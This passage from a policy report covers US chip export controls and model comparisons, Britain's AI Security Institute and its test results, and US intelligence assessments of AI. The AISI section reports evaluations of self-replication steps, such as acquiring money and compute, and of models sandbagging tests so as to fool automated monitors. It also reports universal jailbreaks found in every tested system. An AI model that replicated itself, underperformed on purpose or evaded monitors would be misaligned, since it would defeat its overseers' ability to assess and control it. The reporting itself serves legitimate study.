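| Rewriting software in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 scored nearly as well as the best models on the science and mathematics questions, which are public and on which those models get close to full marks. It did much worse on the two tests whose questions its developers could not have seen. Part of the difference may be due to public questions ending up in V4's training data.

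CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win, so its neutrality is open to doubt. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it has published findings that its superiors can't have liked. In September 2025 it found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's for 35 percent less on average, but eight months later it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

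### How far behind?

Later estimates were mostly a little lower than eight months. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with an American model from the previous December in general ability and with one from February in hacking ability, gaps of six and four months. AISI, the British testing body, estimated in July that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months.

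A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

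Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts on a simulated network with no defenders. This showed that it could attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it access. The testers based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on the browser flaws alone, so it is rougher than their estimates for other models.

Other analysts thought China had almost caught up. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The estimate compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one public benchmark. CAISI's results are a reason to distrust it, because V4 was within six points of GPT-5.5 on public science questions but 34 points behind on PortBench.

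Rankings also change with each release. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). All these estimates compare models by release date, so they can't show how far ahead either country is with unreleased models.

By the summer of 2026, neither side of the argument over chips had clearly won. Chinese companies had neither closed the gap, as one would expect them to if the controls were useless, nor fallen steadily behind. They could also get around a shortage of chips by renting chips abroad or through distillation. On September 8 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models on a large scale. Several Chinese laboratories deny this.

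### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration meanwhile stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. It reversed itself that summer and agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip if the government received 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into its rules in January 2026. It would now consider applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 on the old processing scale and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, remained above the new limit. Exporters also had to get the chips tested in the United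 States, and China could receive no more than half as many as American customers.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia will keep writing software for its chips, while a ban would leave the whole Chinese market to Huawei, China's main chip designer. Opponents reply that Chinese firms lack compute more than anything else, so selling it to them gives away America's clearest advantage. The policy in effect returns to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, because it lets China buy good chips as long as Americans have better ones.

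The Chinese government was reluctant to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had been turning them away, apparently to protect domestic chipmakers. If Chinese officials limit purchases, that weakens both the argument that sales keep China dependent on Nvidia and the fear that the H200 will quickly close China's gap with the United States in AI.

Washington was stricter about other routes. It restricted access to some American models in June 2026, and by November it had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, three years after the Bureau first asked for comments on the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites reports that data centres in Asia suddenly had spare capacity and that Zhipu had delayed new models because it lacked chips. It puts the likely gap at up to nine months, compared with a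 September estimate of three to six.

This is the best sign so far that a shortage of compute slows Chinese developers, but it rests on a few weeks of press reports. American companies were also making distillation harder at the time, so the effect of the rental rules is hard to isolate.

Even an exact figure would not settle the policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many of them are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek, and that they treat China's strengths in other areas as proof that it is catching up even when tests show it months behind. Sullivan's goal has the same gap, because a government that wants the largest possible lead has not defined how large a lead would be enough.

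### Three dates for compute

| Compute as a strategic resource (United States) | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named | By March 2021 | The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence calls for a two-generation lead in chips |
| Measured | September 2025 | CAISI publishes its first comparison of Chinese and American models |
| Acted on | October 2022 | The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts AI chips for the whole of China |

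In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter to stop selling the A100 and H100 to China without a licence, but the October rule was the first to bind every exporter. On the public record, the United States restricted China's compute almost three years before it published a test, by CAISI, of whether Chinese AI was falling behind. Counting that test as a measurement of China's compute is generous, because CAISI examined what Chinese firms had achieved with their compute and did not count how much they had.

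## Britain builds its own testing body, 2021 to 2026

Britain began with testing, whereas the United States restricted China's access to chips before it tested Chinese models. Britain set up a testing body in 2023 and, by September 2026, still had no law aimed at the most capable models.

### Three papers in two years

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 is mostly about skills, investment and regulation. But officials wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning human-level AI whose goals conflict with people's. They were wary of predicting when such AI might arrive, because the big promises of AI had remained "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. They put the effects of existing systems first.

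Two of the ten actions in the chapter on governance concerned the long term. The Office for AI, a policy team, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments. Officials would also work with researchers and the defence and security services on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes. They admitted that the government needed a faster and more precise way to monitor progress in AI.

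In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation that listed existential risks from AGI, those that threaten humanity's survival, among the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team should monitor. "Low probability" is not a term on the Probability Yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, and a reader could take it to mean one in ten or one in a million. Officials were more definite about the danger of overregulation, warning that putting too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms adapt, would hamper innovation.

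By October, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the coming summit at Bletchley Park, had societal harms, deliberate misuse and loss of control as its three main headings. Officials wrote that for loss of control to be catastrophic, AI agents might have to outdo human experts in skills such as political strategy, weapons design or improving themselves. The agents would also have to control something important, such as military or financial systems, either because people gave them control or because they gained it themselves. The forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”* quotes the paper's conclusion that this was a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

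Experts disagreed about how soon such agents might exist. In some surveys, the median AI researcher saw more than a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035, but many others did not expect it within 20 years. The paper's outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who takes loss of control very seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, who later argued that AI is a "normal technology".

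Officials therefore don't seem to have raised their estimate of the danger much between March and October, but they became much franker about how little anyone could measure. They wrote that safety testing was "ad-hoc", with no established standards, and that the government had little capacity to check models itself. The argument for a testing body rested more on these gaps than on any new finding about AI.

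The UK government had also moved away from focusing on AGI, which had been its worry in 2021 and in the white paper. In an annex to the October paper, it argued that a model's risks depend on its capabilities and on how people use it, so a model could be dangerous without being an AGI. That made the problem easier to measure, because testers can check whether a model can break into a server, while testing for AGI requires first agreeing on what it is.

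### How a growth project became a safety institute

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a body with a different purpose. In March 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British expertise in foundation models and help the country benefit from them. In April it gave the taskforce £100 million. By November, the taskforce had become AISI.

Public alarm about AI had grown in the meantime. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites a poll in which 58 percent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release. In March 2023, a week before the white paper came out, well-known AI researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

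In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. A few days later all three signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper from the London think tank CLTR, listed "heightened concern around societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March.

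In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The same month, the government put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was new evidence of what AI could do. Most of the government's other evidence was testimony from researchers and executives about what they feared, and the executives had a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful. The government had little testing capacity of its own, so it could hardly tell how far to believe them.

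### The Bletchley summit

Shortly before the summit, Sunak said the responsible course was to address people's fears about AI "head on", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Ministers, executives and researchers met on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

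The governments wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase is vague enough to cover both a chatbot that misreads an instruction and a system that nobody can switch off, which probably helped the United States and China to sign the same text. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not.

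The declaration is not binding. The governments resolved to study the risks together and develop their own policies, and they encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) show that loss of control also had its own roundtable.

Another document from the summit, a paper on safety testing, had more to do with AISI's later work. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* reports that ten countries, not including China, signed it along with leading technology companies. The paper set out a broad framework for government agencies to test new models and build up the staff and skills to do so. Ministers also launched AISI and told UK Parliament that it would give the public sector the ability to test AI and research its safety.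 They also commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

### What companies let AISI see

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand a model. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, companies give it access through an API, which lets testers send a model questions and tasks while the model stays on the company's computers. AISI sometimes gets access before the public does. It may also receive a version with different safeguards from the public one, which can help testers find out what the model can do when nothing blocks its answers.

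AISI can run only the tests the company allows, which limits what it can learn. Testers often cannot fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Officials wrote in October 2023 that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's ability in a particular field for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Someone who stole the model could therefore fine-tune it to gain abilities that AISI had no chance to see.

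AISI can test a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, without permission. Britain is therefore likely to know less about a closed model whose developer refuses testing than about open models and cooperative companies.

So far, companies have had reasons to cooperate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the AI Security Institute (AISI) helps companies find and fix weaknesses before many people use a system. Ministers also claim that its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards.

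But a tester that depends on companies' goodwill for access has some reason not to embarrass them. The Trends Report names no models or developers in its results. AISI says it wanted to show general trends rather than compare products, and it has named models in other publications, including one on GPT-5.5. Still, a legislator who reads in the report that basic, widely known attacks work on some recent systems can't find out which ones.

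### Two years of test results

AISI published the Trends Report in December 2025. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI had studied more than 30 systems since November 2023. Testers usually gave each model every task ten times and averaged the results. Some tasks were questions that software could mark. Others required a long written plan, such as instructions for a laboratory experiment, or a series of actions on a simulated computer network. AISI also asked specialists to break the models' safeguards and ran trials with members of the public.

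| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Self-replication tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score (2022) | 60% above it (2025) |
| Time an expert needed to defeat safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

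The self-replication result bears most directly on loss of control. If a system could copy itself to other computers, switching off the original would not stop it. To test this, AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The published trend covers only 11 of the tasks, so the full set might show a different trend. By the summer of 2025, two models had scored above 60 percent on those 11.

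In a real escape, a system would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of completing each one, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. The models were also better at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves to new machines and staying there. An average over all the tasks hides this weakness. But a system that could make many attempts would need only one to succeed.

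The AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that current models are unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, and stresses that it has seen the improvement "only in controlled, simplified environments". The tasks also measure how well a model can carry out steps that testers set for it, not whether it is inclined to copy itself. AISI knew of no model that had tried to do so spontaneously.

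AISI plots each result by the model's release date, but it began testing only in November 2023. It must have tested the models from early 2023 months after their release, so officials did not watch the whole rise as it happened.

All these scores would be too low if models deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that did so unprompted. None wrote in its visible reasoning that it meant to underperform, although a few noticed that they were in a test and behaved differently. The search could have missed a model that did not reveal its intention there.

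### How the numbers mislead

Comparisons with experts sound more dramatic than they are. Specialists, most of whom had doctorates, scored only 38 percent on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scores 60 percent higher than they did gets about 61 percent. Answering such questions is also much easier than growing a virus.

AISI tried to find out how much the scores matter in practice. It confirmed in a laboratory that some instructions written by models were workable. In another study, non-experts planned how to recover a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Because odds differ from probabilities, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54 percent with AI, not 94 percent.

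Scores can also understate a model's ability, because they depend partly on how hard the testers try. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. A well-funded attacker might spend much longer on such improvements.

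The charts track the best model so far, so their lines never fall. That suits a government that wants to know the most any system can do, but it shows little about the typical system. The trends also go out of date quickly. The Trends Report estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

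The result on safeguards may be too reassuring. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours comes from two models and one kind of request, and AISI usually found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful request through. For every system they tested, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. More capable models were hardly any better protected than weaker ones, and protection seemed to depend mainly on how much work the company had put into it.

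### Did governments retreat?

While AISI's testers were collecting these results, political leaders were talking less about danger. France hosted the next big summit in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit, and devoted much of it to investment. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

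In June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity. Kraus found that it doesn't contain the word "safety". The leaders' main concerns were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. Two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers, in a voluntary code of conduct, to check whether their models could replicate themselves.

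Kraus concludes that democracies were retreating from AI safety. He attributes this partly to the Trump administration, which saw foreign technology rules as a threat to American companies. But he points out that France opposed strict European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose founders included a former French minister. Companies everywhere were also earning more from AI, which made its benefits easier to see.

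Other evidence suggests that Britain had changed its focus. The government said it had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it did not deal well enough with national security. Under its new name, AISI kept testing for self-replication and sandbagging, and it published its most detailed results ten months after the change. It also kept more of its old agenda than the announcement suggested, since the Trends Report covers political persuasion, misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots.

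In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, said the agency needed to examine "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human control. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library.

Kraus is right about what heads of government said jointly, but the work that British testers and spies went on doing supports the case for a change of focus. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened in 2023 and had largely closed by 2025. AISI survived because the government had created and funded it while the window was open, whereas a law would have needed ministers' support for longer.

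### The missing law

The 2023 white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim that July. A year later it was still delaying legislation, Kraus noted, although it had published a plan for AI's economic opportunities.

The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. For now, if AISI found a model dangerous, ministers would have no AI law they could use to delay its release and would have to persuade the company to delay it.

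| Risks from frontier AI (Britain) | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named | September 2021 | The National AI Strategy mentions the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI |
| Measured | From November 2023 | Government testers begin to evaluate frontier models |
| Acted on | Not by September 2026 | No binding rules for the developers of frontier models |

The date for measurement covers AISI's testing as a whole, but its results on self-replication came later, by mid-2025. The last row leaves out the National Security and Investment Act, which has let ministers review and block takeovers of sensitive AI companies since January 2022. The Act controls who can own a developer but doesn't limit the models the developer builds.

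## What US intelligence told the public about AI each year

Once a year, American intelligence agencies tell Congress and the public which threats to the United States they consider most serious, and AI has been among their subjects since at least 2016. These assessments are judgements, unlike the scores Britain's testers publish, which anyone can compare from one year to the next.

### How the agencies write the assessment

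Congress requires the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* under section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, publishes it. According to the 2026 edition, ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepares it with all the agencies and the wider government.

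The joint assessment's wording is likely to be cautious because so many offices have to accept it, while an agency writing alone can go further. The Defense Intelligence Agency opened its own 2025 report by putting AI first in a list of technologies "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict", as quoted in HSToday's *DIA Releases 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025). The joint assessment that year had no separate section on AI.

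The joint assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year". That favours missiles and drug gangs over threats that may be five years away, but the agencies don't apply the limit strictly. In 2026 they projected that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They made no such projection for AI, perhaps because analysts have no agreed unit for measuring it, as they do for missiles.

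The public version is also incomplete by design. The security researcher Bruce Schneier described the 2016 report as an unclassified summary of a much longer classified document (Schneier (2016), in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*). He added that the report gave the director a chance to shape the debate, set priorities and prepare Congress for budget requests. If the agencies don't mention a danger, they may not know about it, may be keeping what they know secret, or may prefer to talk about something else.

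### From a weakness to a race

The earliest of these warnings concerned threats to AI systems more than threats from them. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, gave it on February 9, 2016, eight months before the White House published its own reports on AI (Clapper (2016), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*). According to The Next Web (2016), he expected that adversaries would increasingly be able to disrupt or deceive AI systems without people being able to tell what had happened. His example was the stock market, where reliance on automated trading had already caused trouble, but he worried most about critical infrastructure and national security networks.

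A later assessment, probably the one from 2017, again treated AI as a cyber issue. SecurityWeek's *AI, IoT and Fake News Highlighted as On-going Cyber Threats* groups AI with internet-connected devices and fake news.

By January 2019 the agencies were writing about a global race to develop AI, which they thought would probably speed up the development of "highly capable, application-specific AI systems with national security implications" (NDU Press, *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment*, 2019). They were right about the race, but the models that alarmed governments a few years later were general-purpose rather than built for particular jobs.

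The table compares six assessments. The entries for 2016 to 2024 follow press accounts and quotations, so "none reported" is weaker evidence than "no".

| Year | Where AI appears | Effects named | Country tied to AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Among technology risks | Attackers deceive AI systems | None reported | None reported |
| 2017 (probably) | Among cyber threats | Cyber | None reported | None reported |
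| 2019 | A sentence on a global race | National security in general | None reported | None reported |
| 2024 | Passages on technology and repression | Economic disruption, new weapons, fake content, surveillance | China, Russia | None reported |
| 2025 | Chapters on China and Russia | Propaganda, surveillance, battlefield use | China, Russia | None in those chapters |
| 2026 | A section of its own, with brief mentions elsewhere | Economic competition, targeting, weapons design, hacking, autonomy | China | Yes |

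### 2024 and the "industrial age"

In 2024 the agencies wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) recounts that they expected both economic benefits and disruption. They also raised the possibility that AI would help develop new chemical weapons, or new materials that could strengthen the Chinese or Russian armed forces.

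They also warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to make fake content and to watch and coerce their own people. They thought governments were likely to use generative AI over "the next several years" for transnational repression, which means intimidating critics who have fled abroad.

At the public hearing that accompanied the report, officials talked mostly about propaganda. Brett Holmgren, the State Department's intelligence chief, predicted that generative AI would make it easier for groups with few resources to interfere in elections. William Burns, the CIA director, said that militants in the Arabian Peninsula had already used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia was already using AI in its influence campaigns in Ukraine.

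### 2025 and what rivals were doing

The next report was narrower. It listed transnational criminals first among the threats, as Steptoe's *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025) notes, and then covered rival states one by one, so AI appeared mainly as something China and Russia were using.

In ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This added little, because China's State Council had published a plan with the same date in 2017. The judgement that the Chinese army "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks" was more informative. The agencies also described a boom in generative AI and a large number of new Chinese models, but they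 did not name DeepSeek in the chapter on China, even though its R1 model had shaken the American stock market two months earlier.

The agencies wrote about Russia's "nascent AI applications on and off the battlefield". Russia had used AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine, and the agencies thought its experience with AI would probably improve its tactics in any future war with the United States or its NATO allies. They also reported that Russia was making convincing deepfakes, or faked recordings of real people, to spread misinformation and fear.

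### 2026 and the sentence on control

AI got its own section in the March 2026 threat assessment, under the heading "Technological Challenges". Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) concludes that the agencies had promoted AI from a supporting capability to a central driver of power and risk. The change was mainly in where the report discussed AI. "AI" appears 22 times in the body of the 2026 report, counting the section heading, and 18 of those uses are in the AI section. In 2025 it appeared 15 times in the chapters on China and Russia alone, so the total rose by at most seven.

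The agencies called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. They wrote that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and they considered this a significant shift in modern warfare. They thought AI could also help design weapons, influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

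The AI section of the 2026 report contains none of the usual probability words. The agencies wrote that AI's impact "will increase" and that AI "has the potential" to do various things, which almost nobody would dispute. In 2025 they had said how sure they were about China's strategy and its army's plans. Readers of the 2027 report will have no stated probability from 2026 to compare it with.

The sentence on control has a similar weakness. The agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. They recommended control but did not assess how it might fail, how likely that was or when it might happen. Later in the section, they added that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment.

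Even so, the agencies' call in March 2026 for caution before broad deployment was notable because the Pentagon was already deploying AI broadly. Two months earlier, Hegseth had told the armed forces to put speed ahead of perfect alignment.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote in her statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (ODNI, 2026). This comes closer to describing loss of control as a threat in its own right, although she gave no example or probability either.

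### A cyber section without AI

In the 2026 section on cyber threats, the agencies discussed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs over about a page and a half. They did not mention AI, even when they reported that ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, were shifting to faster attacks in greater numbers. A reader who read only that section would have missed the clause on cyber operations four pages earlier.

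Gabbard's statement filled part of the gap. She judged that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" and that both attackers and defenders would use it to work faster. She cited an August 2025 operation in which hackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One called the operation "China-run", but she attributed it only to "cyber actors" in her written statement.

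The agencies were vaguer about hacking in general in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025 they named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, Chinese campaigns against American infrastructure and telephone networks, but in 2026 they named neither. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) praise the general analysis of cyber threats but complain that the agencies hedged on specific operations then under way. The agencies may therefore have left out the link between AI and hacking because the text was shorter and more general, not because they believed AI was irrelevant to hacking.

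### Where disinformation went

The chapters on China and Russia in the 2025 report each had a heading for "malign influence activities". The 2026 report had neither heading. It used the word "disinformation" once, in a list of Russian methods that also included sabotage and manipulation of energy markets, and did not connect it with AI.

In discussing the omission, Defense One notes that over the previous two years Republicans and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end programmes that monitored misinformation, and closed a State Department office that worked on it. An agency that reported a growing threat from AI-made propaganda would have drawn attention to the defences the administration had just removed.

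The article mostly contrasts 2026 with 2024 and plays down what the agencies wrote in 2025. The 2025 report describes the purpose of Russian deepfakes, although the article claims it only mentions them. The report also covers AI-generated news anchors that pro-China accounts used in 2024 to divide Americans over drugs, immigration and abortion. So the sharpest break came between the 2025 and 2026 reports, both published by the same administration. The change could still have a political cause, because the administration had been in office for only two months when the 2025 report appeared, and officials may have drafted much of it earlier.

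Gabbard came closest to an official explanation when she said that the 2026 report followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to the homeland. The agencies also advised in the foreword against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. Neither comment mentions disinformation.

Less political explanations don't work very well. The new report is organised by type of threat, which removed most of the country chapters that contained the old headings, but its cyber section still covers each country in turn. The agencies were still interested in online persuasion, and wrote at length about Islamist groups that use short videos to recruit teenagers. The report's one-year horizon included the congressional elections of November 2026, which should have made foreign propaganda more relevant. Allies were still worried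 too. The day before the report came out, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

Politics is the most likely explanation, though only the drafts could prove it. The agencies' reporting on other subjects shows signs of political influence too. In 2025 they reported a steep fall in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs and suggested that naloxone, which reverses overdoses, might be the reason. In 2026 they reported another fall without mentioning naloxone, and Gabbard wrote that it had happened "under President Trump's leadership".

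If politics shaped the 2026 report, it did so mainly through the choice of subjects. The agencies wrote almost nothing about Russia and China using AI for propaganda, though they did not deny it. Analysts can accept an omission more easily than a false statement, and readers are less likely to notice it. The judgements in the series are still useful evidence of what officials believe, but readers can infer little from the absence of one.

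### "Digital nuclear weapons"

Officials sounded more alarmed within months. In May 2026 Dan Richard, a senior technology official at the CIA, called models with advanced hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, a "reflection point" for agencies that handle the government's most sensitive information (Konkel, 2026, *Advanced AI models bring government to 'reflection point,' CIA official says*).

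On June 30 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an audience in Washington that he had discussed frontier models with many of the president's advisers. He said it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He made the comparison shortly after saying he had raised the rank of the CIA's cyber centre, but he did not limit the comparison to hacking.

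Governments usually guard nuclear weapons closely and try to stop others from getting them, but Ratcliffe concluded that the CIA should adopt AI faster. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," he said, though he added that only people can decide which path to follow. He was speaking at an Amazon event to companies he wanted as suppliers, and he offered no evidence for comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The speech shows how senior officials had begun to talk about AI among themselves. It is much weaker evidence of what the agencies' analysts had concluded, because no other agency had to agree to it.

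The journalist Ken Klippenstein reads the March assessment more calmly. In his view, the agencies think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there", and he agrees (Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*). He points out that the agencies mention neither human extinction nor superintelligence.

He also cites a Department of Homeland Security assessment from 2024, which lists five problems:

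- disinformation and election interference
- hacking and financial crime
- radicalisation by violent extremists
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- tampering with AI's safety controls and training data

Most of these, he argues, existed long before AI.

Klippenstein quotes three sentences from the 2026 report and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies wrote about AI's dangers, but the report also covers targeting, weapons design and cyber operations. Those passages mostly support him, though, because they describe AI being used for work armies have always done, such as choosing targets and designing weapons. Montgomery and Yang likewise describe AI in the report as a force multiplier.

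The passages on control fit his account less well. A machine that acts against its owner's wishes is a new kind of threat, not a larger version of an old one, and the agencies mentioned it, though only briefly. Their silence on extinction is also weak evidence that they dismiss the idea, because a public report about the coming year would probably leave it out anyway.

Ratcliffe and Klippenstein disagree less than their language suggests. Hacking is decades old, but AI could magnify it enough to justify comparing the result to a new class of weapon. Their disagreement is over how much AI will magnify hacking, and the agencies have published no estimate.

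### Order and delay

The agencies tended to write about an effect after evidence for it was public. Automated trading had disrupted markets before Clapper warned that machines could be deceived, and militants and Russian propagandists were using generative AI by the time of the 2024 hearing. The agencies took longer to write about the use of AI in targeting, which US Central Command confirmed in February 2024, two years before they called it a significant shift in warfare.

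On human control, by contrast, the agencies cited no incident. British officials had written about non-aligned AI in September 2021, four and a half years earlier.

The delay over hacking was shorter but more awkward. The agencies used information available up to March 14, 2026, and by May a CIA official thought new models required a rethink. The next annual assessment was not due until 2027, so officials had to update the public in other ways, including speeches and a June statement from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

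| AI in US threat assessments | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named | By February 2016 | Clapper warns that adversaries could deceive AI systems |
| Measured | No public measurement by March 2026 | The 2026 section on AI gives no figures for capability or harm |
| Acted on | None | The assessments inform Congress but bind nobody |

These dates cover only the public versions, and members of Congress may have read earlier warnings in the classified ones.

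## How official forecasts of AI-enabled hacking changed, 2024 to 2026

American intelligence agencies have published few probabilities about AI, but British analysts published two sets on AI-enabled hacking, in January 2024 and May 2025, which readers can check against what happened. Several of the forecasts held up. However, the analysts expected the most worrying ability to come from skilled, well-funded groups with their own specialised models, and in April 2026 it came instead from a general-purpose model built by an American company.

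### The British forecasts of 2024 and 2025

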